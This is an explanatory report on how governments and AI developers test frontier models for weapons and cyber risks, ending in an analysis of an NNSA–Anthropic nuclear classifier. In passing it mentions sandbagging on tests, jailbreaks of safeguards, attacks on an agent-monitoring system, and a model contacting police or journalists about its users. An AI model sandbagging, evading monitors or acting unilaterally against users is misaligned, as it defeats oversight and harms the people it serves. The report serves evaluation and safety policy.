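# Government national-security expertise in the testing of frontier AI models

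## Who tests frontier AI models for national-security threats, and how?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The skills that make such a model useful to a chemist or a programmer could also help someone make a poison or break into a power company's computers. Developers therefore test their most capable models for dangerous uses, mostly before release.

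Governments also test frontier models. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run such tests since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

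An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a stated scoring method. Some resemble written exams. Others involve red teaming, in which specialists imitate attackers to find harmful abilities or weak protections.

### The five steps of a test

People who test AI models for weapons risks write the threat model, build the tasks, draw out the model's ability, grade the answers, and judge what the grade means for real danger. A bakery worried that a new model could help a rival copy its secret cake recipe would follow the same five steps. Official guidance sometimes divides the process differently. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft for comment in January 2026, has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. That draft covers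 only automated tests, but national-security testing often needs people as well.

A threat model describes who might do harm, with what resources, by which steps, and where an AI model could help. A bakery owner, for example, might fear that an amateur with a home kitchen, a free month and one slice of cake will copy the recipe. The amateur has to identify the ingredients, guess the proportions, find the right oven settings, and work out why early attempts collapse. An AI model cannot taste the slice, so it would be little help in identifying the ingredients, but it could help a great deal in explaining the collapsed cakes. A trained pastry chef would not need that help, so the threat model for a chef would be different. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, says that turning evaluation results into a risk assessment requires detailed threat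 modelling, which often depends on highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might take them.

Next, the testers build tasks, each representing a stage where the model could help. Written questions, such as "my cake rises and then sinks in the middle; what should I change?", are the quickest to run because a computer can put hundreds of them to a model. Agent tasks take longer because the model must use software tools to carry out a chain of actions by itself. For cyber tests, UK AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden item in a target computer system. Expert red teamers either work through a fixed scenario with the model or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets.

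If the threat is an amateur attacker, the test questions should resemble an amateur's, and UK AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. The tasks should also cover the whole threat model. The institute found that performance varied greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so a low score in one area doesn't show that a model is weak in the others. Testers cannot ask anyone to build the actual weapon, so they use a harmless proxy task of similar difficulty. Experts in the subject then have to check that skill at the proxy goes with skill at the real task.

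Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and computing time, to bring out a model's full ability. It matters because a model's first reply can be a poor guide to what a determined user could get from it. Testers measuring a model's baking ability, for example, can reword their questions, change the settings that control how varied the replies are, train the model further on baking problems, connect it to a recipe database, and let it revise its own answers. UK AISI used methods of all these kinds in 2024 but still thought it had a long way to go before it could claim to have drawn out as much as a well-motivated actor might.

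Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Testers make the opposite error, overstating the danger, when they refine their prompts on the same questions they later score, so the institute keeps practice tasks and test tasks separate. A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which is known as sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave several outside organisations access to its models' written reasoning, where sandbagging might show.

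Whoever grades the answers has to know what a right answer looks like. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but open questions reveal more about what a model can do. For open questions, an expert writes a rubric that lists what a complete or partly correct answer must contain. At UK AISI, a second language model marks the answers against the rubric, and the institute calibrates that model's marks against those of human experts. Partial marks show how close a model is to a level it has not yet reached. In the bakery's case, only the owner can write a reliable rubric, because wrong proportions may look just as plausible as the right ones to anyone else.

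To judge whether a model adds to a threat, testers need to know its uplift, meaning how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with the model than with the other tools available. A test score of 80 per cent does not show this, because a novice might have got just as far with a good reference book. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group of novices the model, give another group only reference books and internet search, and compare their results on the same task. Such studies take a long time and need careful design, and UK AISI considers it impractical to run them for every ability of concern. Testers therefore rely on their own judgement and on baselines, which are the scores of human experts, novices or earlier models on the same tasks. UK AISI warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Even a well-run uplift study does not show whether a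 person who is able to cause harm would choose to do so.

Short deadlines limit how thoroughly testers can do all this. In the scheme that UK AISI was piloting in 2024, automated tests came first and took a few days. A surprising result would trigger one to two weeks of closer work by hand, and a large jump in ability or a worrying finding would lead to full expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, over several weeks. This saves time, but it relies on the quick tests catching whatever the slower ones would have caught. A model that wrongly passes the quick tests may never get the slower ones, and the institute listed whether the quick tests are sufficient as an open scientific question. To protect quality under deadline, the institute also writes down its methods, its scoring rules and the form of its expected claims before it receives the model.

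A good test result does not amount to official approval of a model. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* says the tests "are not 'government safety certificates.'"

### What a model can do, and whether its protections hold

All five steps above concern the model's ability. Whether the company's protections would stop the rival baker is a separate question, though people often confuse the two.

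Safeguards are protections that stop a model from giving harmful help. The developer might train its model to refuse questions about the bakery's cake. It might also add a classifier, a separate program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, and close the accounts of people who keep asking. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes three kinds of safeguards. "System safeguards" limit what a person with access can get out of the system, "access safeguards" keep dangerous people out altogether, and "maintenance safeguards" keep the other two kinds working over time.

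These safeguards interfere with tests of a model's abilities. When a model refuses a request, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or has been trained not to show it. Developers get around this by supplying a reduced-safeguard model, which has some or all safeguards removed. OpenAI uses the term "helpful-only" for a model that answers any request, even a harmful one. NIST reports that companies frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

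Testing safeguards requires the product as sold, with every protection switched on. Testers look for jailbreaks, ways of wording or disguising a request so that it gets past the protections. An ordinary customer who tried this would usually break the terms of service, but CAISI's agreements with developers waive those terms, as NIST (2026) noted in a briefing for its advisory committee.

Testing a model with and without its safeguards can lead to different conclusions about whether it is fit for release. A highly capable model may be fit for release only while its safeguards hold, whereas a model without dangerous capabilities may need no safeguards. UK AISI asks for both versions so that it can judge the safeguards in light of the model's capabilities. Safeguard results can also become outdated because people keep finding new jailbreaks after release, so UK AISI recommends that developers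 reassess their safeguards regularly, even if they were good enough at launch.

Organizations use the term "red teaming" differently. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that measure AI systems, treats "safeguard" testing and "red-team" testing as one category. OpenAI likewise reserves "red teaming" for attacks on safeguards, and uses "subject-matter expert probing" for sessions in which specialists explore what a model can do. At UK AISI, expert red teaming covers both. Some red teaming has little to do with weapons knowledge. In July 2025, a CAISI team worked with OpenAI to look for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. When a company or a ministry announces that a red team has examined a model, it is useful to ask which version of the model the team had.

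### What the companies already do

Much of the testing happens inside the companies. Twelve of them published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. These policies describe how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks. They typically contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework reached 34 per cent, the worst 8 and the median 18. Much of the shortfall came from noncommittal wording, such as "may consider", even for decisions as large as whether to stop development. The scores apply only to written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

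Companies run their own tests and hire outside specialists to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try a helpful-only model on biological scenarios they had devised, and to score how much it would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. The company offers to pay them whatever the result, and reviews what they write before they publish it. Summaries appear in the system card, a document that a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The public can therefore read a fair amount about these tests, but mostly in a form that the developer has approved.

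### The government bodies and their secrets

CAISI is the main point of contact between AI companies and the US government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, though CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation. That same autumn, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

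CAISI's own staff know more about measuring AI than about warheads or nerve agents, so it convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, through which specialists from other agencies join in testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists among the founding members the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

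Two agencies with especially closely guarded knowledge are the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects national-security computer systems. NIST listed the NSA, as part of the Defense Department, among the taskforce's founding members in November 2024. The NSA gained a further role in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under that order, the agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

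A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance may then see it, in approved rooms and on approved computers. The government grants a clearance after looking into a person's background, including any criminal record, debts and foreign ties. Even with a clearance, people may see only what their job requires.

If a test's threat model or rubric contains classified facts, the people who write the test, run it and read the detailed results all need clearances, and the model has to run on an approved computer. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST says CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing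 in classified settings. The White House order provides for sharing assessments from the NSA's cyber benchmark with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model has crossed the benchmark's threshold without seeing the questions.

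## Why can a developer not assess some threats on its own?

Suppose a developer wanted to test whether its model could help an adversary copy a weapon whose design is classified. The government would refuse to share the design, since every extra copy could leak. The developer would not know which adversaries had been gathering information about the weapon, or how skilled their scientists were. It might not find enough specialists to run the test. It would also be under commercial pressure to release the model soon.

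An AI company that tests for weapons risks may be legally barred from holding some of the knowledge it needs, such as how to design nuclear weapons. It usually has little intelligence on what hostile states and groups can do or want to do. It may be unable to recruit enough specialists in subjects where there are few. Its commercial interests can also discourage it from finding a problem.

Secrecy, missing intelligence and a shortage of specialists leave gaps in a developer's expertise. Commercial interest is a separate problem, because a company could employ the world's best weapons scientists and still be reluctant to hear from them in the week of a launch.

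### What a company may lack at each step

A threat model describes an attacker, so writing one requires some knowledge of real attackers. Companies can see how people misuse their products, and Microsoft and OpenAI work together to monitor attack activity, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). But a company sees only what people do on its own systems. It cannot see whether a group has rented a laboratory, hired a chemist, or switched from one kind of weapon to another. An intelligence agency may know these things but be unable to share them because, as CSET points out, doing so could reveal secret sources or methods. Without that knowledge, a company may carefully prepare for the wrong attacker, such as amateurs when the more serious danger is a trained team stuck on a single step.

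An expert must also check the harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones in a test. In much of biology, a company can hire that expert. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a test of how well models solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on it in 2025. Writing such a test requires skilled virologists more than secret information.

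Some of the hardest parts of nuclear weapons work are secret, so a developer without access to them cannot tell whether a proxy test has left them out. Test questions can also be sensitive, because a list of good questions about a weapon shows what its writer thinks is important.

Developers are strongest at the elicitation step. Their engineers built the model, can train it further, and have plenty of computing power. But they may not notice when a wrong answer is one correction away from being right. A specialist notices this and asks the follow-up question. The obstacle is more often the difficulty of recruiting specialists than secrecy. Commercial interest also matters, because each extra week of elicitation costs money and, if it changes the result at all, will probably make the model look more dangerous.

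The damage from a lack of expertise is hardest to see in grading. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 20 of which would help an attacker. A specialist recognises 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags 4 of the other 80, while a non-specialist recognises only 10 and wrongly flags 16.

| | Specialist | Non-specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers flagged as helpful to an attacker | 22 | 26 |
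| Of these, truly helpful | 18 | 10 |
| Of these, harmless | 4 | 16 |
| Truly helpful answers missed | 2 | 10 |

The non-specialist missed half of the dangerous answers, and most of the answers the non-specialist flagged were harmless. These errors are not apparent from the headline rates, which are similar at 22 per cent for the specialist and 26 per cent for the non-specialist. If engineers then train the model to refuse answers like those the non-specialist flagged, they will spend most of their effort blocking ordinary chemistry.

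These errors distort comparisons between models even more. Suppose the company's next model gives 40 truly helpful answers out of 100, twice as many as before. With the same error rates, the specialist's count rises from 22 to 39, and the non-specialist's from 26 to 32. A company that had promised stronger safeguards at 35 flagged answers would add them if it relied on the specialist's count, but not if it relied on the non-specialist's.

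Automated grading doesn't solve this problem. If a company calibrates its grading model against non-specialists, the model will repeat their mistakes. The company also can't measure how often its graders make mistakes unless someone who knows the right answers checks a sample, which is a problem if the answers are classified. The actual difference between graders may be much smaller than in the example, and in a subject with good textbooks a competent chemist might grade nearly as well as a government scientist.

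Even a developer that grades a model's answers perfectly must still judge uplift, or how much those answers would help an attacker, which depends on what the attacker already has. A good explanation of the chemistry adds nothing for a group that has already solved the problem, while a small hint could matter a great deal to a group that lacks only that. Egan and colleagues add that companies are poorly placed to weigh harm that falls far outside their business, such as damage to critical infrastructure or to relations between states.

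This last judgement also determines whether the product is released, so it is under the most commercial pressure. CSET notes that a company may feel pushed to release a model that crosses its own risk threshold because a competitor, perhaps in China, may release a similar one anyway.

### The claim that governments hold the missing expertise

Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands" because the government has the duty to protect national security, while a few companies hold most of the technical knowledge of AI. They argue that private incentives alone will not control the danger, and that officials are needed to say what a new ability means for national security. In July 2025, the White House assigned CAISI tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and Egan and colleagues write that only government expertise and classified data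 allow a thorough assessment. CSET makes a similar but more modest case. It proposes that the government add to what companies already do by sharing intelligence and security experience, and that CAISI and the national laboratories continue to use classified datasets when they test models for chemical and biological risks.

Both think tanks cite the same working example, the NNSA's tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. The example shows that a company and a weapons agency can work together, but not how much Anthropic would have missed without the agency. Measuring that would require giving the same answers to company and government graders and comparing the results. This comparison is hardly necessary to support the argument from secrecy, because graders who have never seen the right answer cannot mark against it, but the comparison would be worthwhile in subjects where most of the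 knowledge is public.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that government testers bring useful expertise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the two institutes with expertise in national security, machine learning and the science of measurement, and says that outside analysis helps the company spot problems it might otherwise miss. In a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, Anthropic said that expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling helps governments evaluate particular lines of attack when combined with skill in machine learning.

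Companies have reason to praise a government that may one day regulate them, so the results of government testing are better evidence of its value than their praise. OpenAI reported that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that UK AISI's work on biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. These findings were valuable, but they came from people skilled at attacking software and AI systems, and OpenAI does not mention classified information in its account of them. They show that skilled outsiders can find problems a company has missed, but not that only a government could have found them.

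The evidence on commercial interest is also mixed. Egan and colleagues write that Google agreed in Seoul in 2024 to report publicly on what its models could do. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it published a brief model card three weeks after the launch, and fuller safety results took more than a month.

Openness can harm a company. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when encouraged to take initiative, often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or to journalists. The company drew criticism for this, although others later found in tests that several leading models sometimes did the same. In another case, lawyers reportedly advised a frontier developer not to work with the government on tests related to weapons of mass destruction, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

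A company whose model helped in an attack could expect lawsuits and lost customers, so it has a commercial reason to look for problems early. Anthropic and OpenAI both invited government testers in, though no law required it. A developer's incentive to avoid finding problems is probably strongest close to a launch, and for harms that would fall mainly on people who are not its customers.

### What hiring and outside evaluators can fix

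A developer that lacks expertise can hire specialists, and former officials are the easiest to find. A retired weapons scientist or intelligence analyst can improve a threat model, suggest better tasks and recognise a nonsensical answer. Hiring them eases the shortage of specialists but does much less to overcome secrecy, because former officials must still protect classified information. Even a remark such as "I wouldn't worry about that step" may reveal some of it. Their knowledge of adversaries also goes out of date, since they no longer see new reports.

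Staff with current clearances could, in principle, see the new reports. Some AI companies already do defence work. Egan and colleagues report that the Defense Department gave leading ones contracts of $200 million in July 2025. But the government decides which secrets a cleared employee needs for the job, and someone who reads a classified rubric cannot explain it to uncleared colleagues. Cleared staff can therefore narrow the gaps in secret knowledge and intelligence only as far as the government allows. This arrangement is sensible, but the company is then relying on the government's expertise rather than assessing the threat on its own.

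Contractors help mainly with recruitment. A company that needs a virologist for three weeks can hire one without employing them permanently, and OpenAI's panels of biology experts work on roughly that principle. But hiring ordinary contractors does not give a company the right to see classified information.

Outside organisations run federally funded research and development centres for the US government. Egan and colleagues count 44 of them and note that they may use sensitive government data that most contractors never see. They suggest that CAISI use one to make up for its shortage of staff. Such a centre could bring specialists and secret knowledge to a test, but it gets its access from the government, which would still have to agree to the work.

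Hiring these experts does not remove the commercial interest, because the company still decides what to ask them and whether to act on their answers. Private evaluators come closer to removing it. UK AISI lists independence, including the freedom to choose which risks to test for, as one of the main benefits of outside testing. The best-known private evaluator is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new weaknesses.

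METR has also seen nonpublic evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company shared an internal review and some of its own monitoring results.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. These evaluators can see tests that the company chose not to publish, and can ask why a worrying result disappeared between drafts. This addresses commercial interest more directly than hiring does. The arrangement is still voluntary, though, and a company can normally ask an evaluator to leave.

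Anthropic has proposed firmer rules for the most advanced developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, each developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. Under the proposal, a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out lenient ones.

An evaluator embedded at a developer still lacks a security clearance and the resources of an intelligence service. The work that METR lists for 2026 is mostly about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes and AI systems that speed up AI research. That work depends on understanding models, and knowing how a nerve agent behaves in storage would not help much with it.

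A government could give private evaluators security clearances and lend them secret material, but attackers might steal it. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that also held weapons data would be a more tempting target.

Anthropic wants governments to be involved even when private evaluators do the testing. In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it said that governments need to facilitate the measurement of cyber, weapons and other global security risks, and that private evaluators should be among those measuring them.

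### What governments lack

Governments, by contrast, may know the weapon and the adversary but too little about the model, and they have less money for people who could explain it to them. Egan and colleagues report that NIST received just under $1.1 billion in fiscal year 2025, of which CAISI got between $10 million and $20 million. They recommend $59.2 million a year for CAISI. UK AISI was due to receive about $88 million for 2026. METR, a private non-profit, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Those commitments may cover several years, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show that a private non-profit can raise money on this scale.

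Pay is part of the problem. The best-paid job in NIST's 2025 budget request for AI evaluation paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares, for a role on its evaluation team. Egan and colleagues observe that testing a frontier model takes much the same skills as building one, so the government is competing with every AI company for the same people. Private firms also hold almost 94 per cent of the computing power in the United States.

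Even a well-funded institute needs the developer's help to understand the model. UK AISI's team needed OpenAI to provide unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the program that monitors conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so the testers could examine the others one at a time, and it says some failures would have been much harder to find without this access. A government team working from outside, as an ordinary customer, would waste much of its expertise on getting past the model's outer protections.

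American security specialists seem well aware that their government lacks technical skill in AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. All the respondents were based in the United States, and 87 per cent had worked for its government or still did. Asked in an open question what the security community least understands about AI, many described a shortage of technical skill inside government that leaves it dependent on what companies say. Others said the government has no independent means of testing AI systems. Some feared that companies would use this dependence to shape policy in their own favour.

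These answers deserve some weight, because people rarely volunteer that their own side lacks skill. But the survey cannot show how common the view is. The institute recruited people through its own contacts and their suggestions, which probably favoured those already worried about AI, and the open questions were optional, so the report gives no percentages for these two complaints. The funding came from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely.

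Only 15 per cent of respondents said they had expertise in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of those with government experience, just 9 per cent had worked in the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

The complaint about testing also seems inconsistent with the dozens of evaluations that CAISI has run. This may be partly because many respondents were thinking of testing the systems that the armed forces buy and use, which is different work from checking a new model for dangerous abilities. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how well various measures would reduce catastrophic risks, testing and evaluation came top. About 74 per cent of respondents rated it four or five out of five, although a summary in the same document gives the figure as 79 per cent. So the specialists who doubt that the government can test AI mostly belong to a group that thinks testing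 is worth doing.

Governments are less able to draw out a model's full capabilities (elicitation), which weakens the case for leaving tests to officials alone. This does little to weaken the case for involving them, because a government could improve its elicitation with better pay and more computers, but a company can't gain access to secret files by spending more. Government testers are independent of commercial interests, but they can come under political pressure.

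### Which threats are beyond companies

Nuclear weapons design is the clearest case of a threat that a developer cannot assess on its own. A developer can and should test its model on published physics, but it cannot lawfully compile the full set of correct answers needed to grade the model, even if it hires experts. The same is true of any part of a chemical or biological test that relies on classified data.

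In every field, a developer also cannot determine whether a particular state or group lacks exactly what a model supplies. The developer can guess, sometimes well, but only an intelligence service is likely to have the evidence, and even that service may not.

Most other chemical and biological risks are harder for companies to assess, but not impossible. Much of the science is public, universities train people in it, and a company willing to pay can build good tasks and find competent graders. But few people know both the science and how someone might misuse it, and several companies and governments are competing to hire them. Companies have a similar recruitment problem when they test a model in a language that hardly anyone on their staff speaks.

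AI companies may be ahead of many governments in cybersecurity. They employ security engineers, see attacks on their own systems, and can test a model against practice networks without secret data. But they cannot tell on their own whether a model has passed the NSA's classified threshold, or whether it would get through defences that a foreign government has kept hidden. When testing safeguards, a company needs no state secrets to find out whether a jailbreak works, but it may need a specialist to judge whether the resulting answer is dangerous.

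## How do nuclear weapons specialists test a commercial model?

In April 2024, NNSA specialists began asking Claude 3 Sonnet, an ordinary commercial model, about nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not have run the same test alone, because American law treats nuclear weapons information differently from almost every other kind of secret.

### Secret from the start

Most government secrets are classified because an official decides that disclosing them would do damage, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes a whole category of nuclear information, called "Restricted Data", secret by definition. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except information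 that officials have declassified or moved to another category. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricted data*, such information is secret "when originated or by operation of the law", so nobody has to mark it as classified first, and lawyers call it "born secret".

The definition has no exception for private work, so read literally, it covers even a hobbyist's bomb design. The Energy Department applies the law more narrowly. Under *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* in the Code of Federal Regulations (RD stands for Restricted Data), only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary can classify information that a private party produced without government involvement, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision but need not give details. For new information in general, the head of the department's Office of Classification considers,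 among other things, whether it would help terrorists build a weapon, and whether experts already know it so widely that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official cannot classify the information.

An AI company's notes on nuclear physics do not automatically become classified, but the company still has no way to get an answer key for testing its model. If it writes one itself, it cannot tell which answers are right, and the Energy Secretary could classify the correct ones. Government officials cannot lawfully give the answers to staff without clearances.

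The same regulations give officials starting points for deciding what is secret. Several of them form natural pairs:

| Officials presume secret | Officials presume unclassified |
| --- | --- |
| Detailed designs of nuclear explosives, including retired ones | Basic physics, chemistry, mathematics and engineering |
| Details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material | General descriptions of how producers make it |
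| How materials behave inside a nuclear explosion, where this is useful mainly for weapons | Properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure |
| Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not need | Civilian power reactors, apart from enrichment technology |

Safe and dangerous answers about nuclear technology usually cover the same subject and differ only in detail. A chatbot may explain in general terms how a plant produces nuclear material, and a tester has to notice when the explanation reaches a critical step. Someone who has never seen the secret details will often miss it.

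### Taking the model to the secrets

The NNSA's testers used Claude in a top-secret environment because an ordinary chatbot would have sent their sensitive questions to a company's servers. Anthropic prepared the environment through its partnership with Amazon's cloud-computing business. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in such a setting before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

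The NNSA could run the test in secret, but it still had to tell Anthropic about the results without revealing classified information. If a model suggested 50 ways to build some part of a weapon, and the NNSA reported that number 31 was correct, the report would give away the secret. A bare score would be safer, but engineers cannot repair much with one because they need to know which conversations to stop.

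After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic found a solution, which Anthropic described in August 2025. The NNSA used what its testers had learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build a classifier.

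Anthropic then tested the classifier. Real conversations would have been the best test material, but sharing them with the NNSA would have compromised users' privacy. The company instead took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

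The arrangement works because the NNSA only had to identify which kinds of conversation should cause concern. That information often isn't secret, even though the correctness of a weapon design is. The bakery owner from earlier could similarly tell her shop assistants to fetch her whenever a customer asks about both resting times and oven humidity in one visit, which would let them spot a spy without knowing the recipe.

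A precise list of warning signs catches more than a vague one, but it also reveals more to anyone who reads it. The NNSA presumably held back some indicators that would have improved the classifier, and nobody outside the agency can say how much this reduced its accuracy.

### Ninety-six per cent of what?

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. The remaining 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts went undetected. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) at first described these as harmless conversations that the classifier had wrongly flagged, and Axios later corrected the story.

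The 96 per cent figure made the headlines, but it is the least informative of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts in the test. Almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about nearly all of them.

The three rates are, however, enough to estimate the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. These misses made up 3.8 per cent of all the prompts and 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts. If the total was only slightly above 300, the best-fitting whole numbers are 12 misses among about 230 harmful prompts and no false alarms among about 85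 harmless ones.

Eighty-five is a small number on which to rest a claim of no false alarms. Let *p* be the true share of harmless conversations that the classifier would flag. The chance that it flags none of 85 is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 85 times. To find the highest *p* that the result leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^85 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/85 ≈ 3.5 per cent.

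When a reasonably large test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the true failure rate. Here the limit is a false-alarm rate of about 3.5 per cent, or 35,000 false alarms in a million harmless nuclear conversations. With 150 harmless prompts, it would have been 2 per cent, or 20,000 false alarms. To show that the rate was below one in a thousand, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts and no false alarms.

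The classifier's true false-alarm rate may be far below the upper limit. But a classifier with a rate of 1 per cent would have had about a 43 per cent chance of getting through 85 harmless prompts without a mistake. If 100 in every million conversations about nuclear subjects were dangerous (an invented figure), that classifier would catch about 95 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would then have to look at more than 100 flagged conversations to find each dangerous one. Eighty-five prompts are too few to support Anthropic's conclusion that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions".

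The true miss rate is also uncertain, since 12 misses in 230 are compatible with a rate from about 3 to 9 per cent. Someone who tried 20 different wordings, each with an independent 5.2 per cent chance of evading the classifier, would get at least one through about two times in three. But the classifier would flag nearly all the other attempts, so it is much more useful if the company watches for repeated flags from one account than if it judges each conversation separately.

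These calculations all assume that the test prompts resemble what people really type and that the final test used new prompts, but both assumptions are open to doubt. Anthropic wrote the prompts to be clear examples, and it refined the classifier over several rounds using the NNSA's comments on such prompts. It called the testing preliminary and did not report whether it had kept practice prompts and test prompts separate, as UK AISI does.

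Live use showed the classifier's weaknesses more clearly. Anthropic ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic and found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news, so its true false-alarm rate is not zero. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless because it had more context.

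The company also says that the classifier caught some of its own red teamers, who were deliberately sending worrying prompts and did not know it was running. This is mildly encouraging because it shows that the classifier can catch people who are not trying to avoid it, but a real weapons programme would probably be more careful. Anthropic published no rates for live traffic, where there are no known right answers to check the flags against.

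### The case that none of this matters much

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still think the classifier targets the wrong risk. The basic science of the atomic bomb dates from the 1940s, and American officials presume that basic science is unclassified. A chatbot that explains nuclear fission provides information people can already find in a library. A model trained only on public text has probably never seen a secret design, so if a tester finds no secrets in its answers, that result may reflect its training data more than its ability.

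A capable model can combine scattered facts, do calculations and suggest why something failed, so it might supply a detail that no public source contains. Only a person who already knew the detail would recognise it. The NNSA therefore has good reason to look for such details, but this is not evidence that it has found any, and no public result shows that a model has ever produced one.

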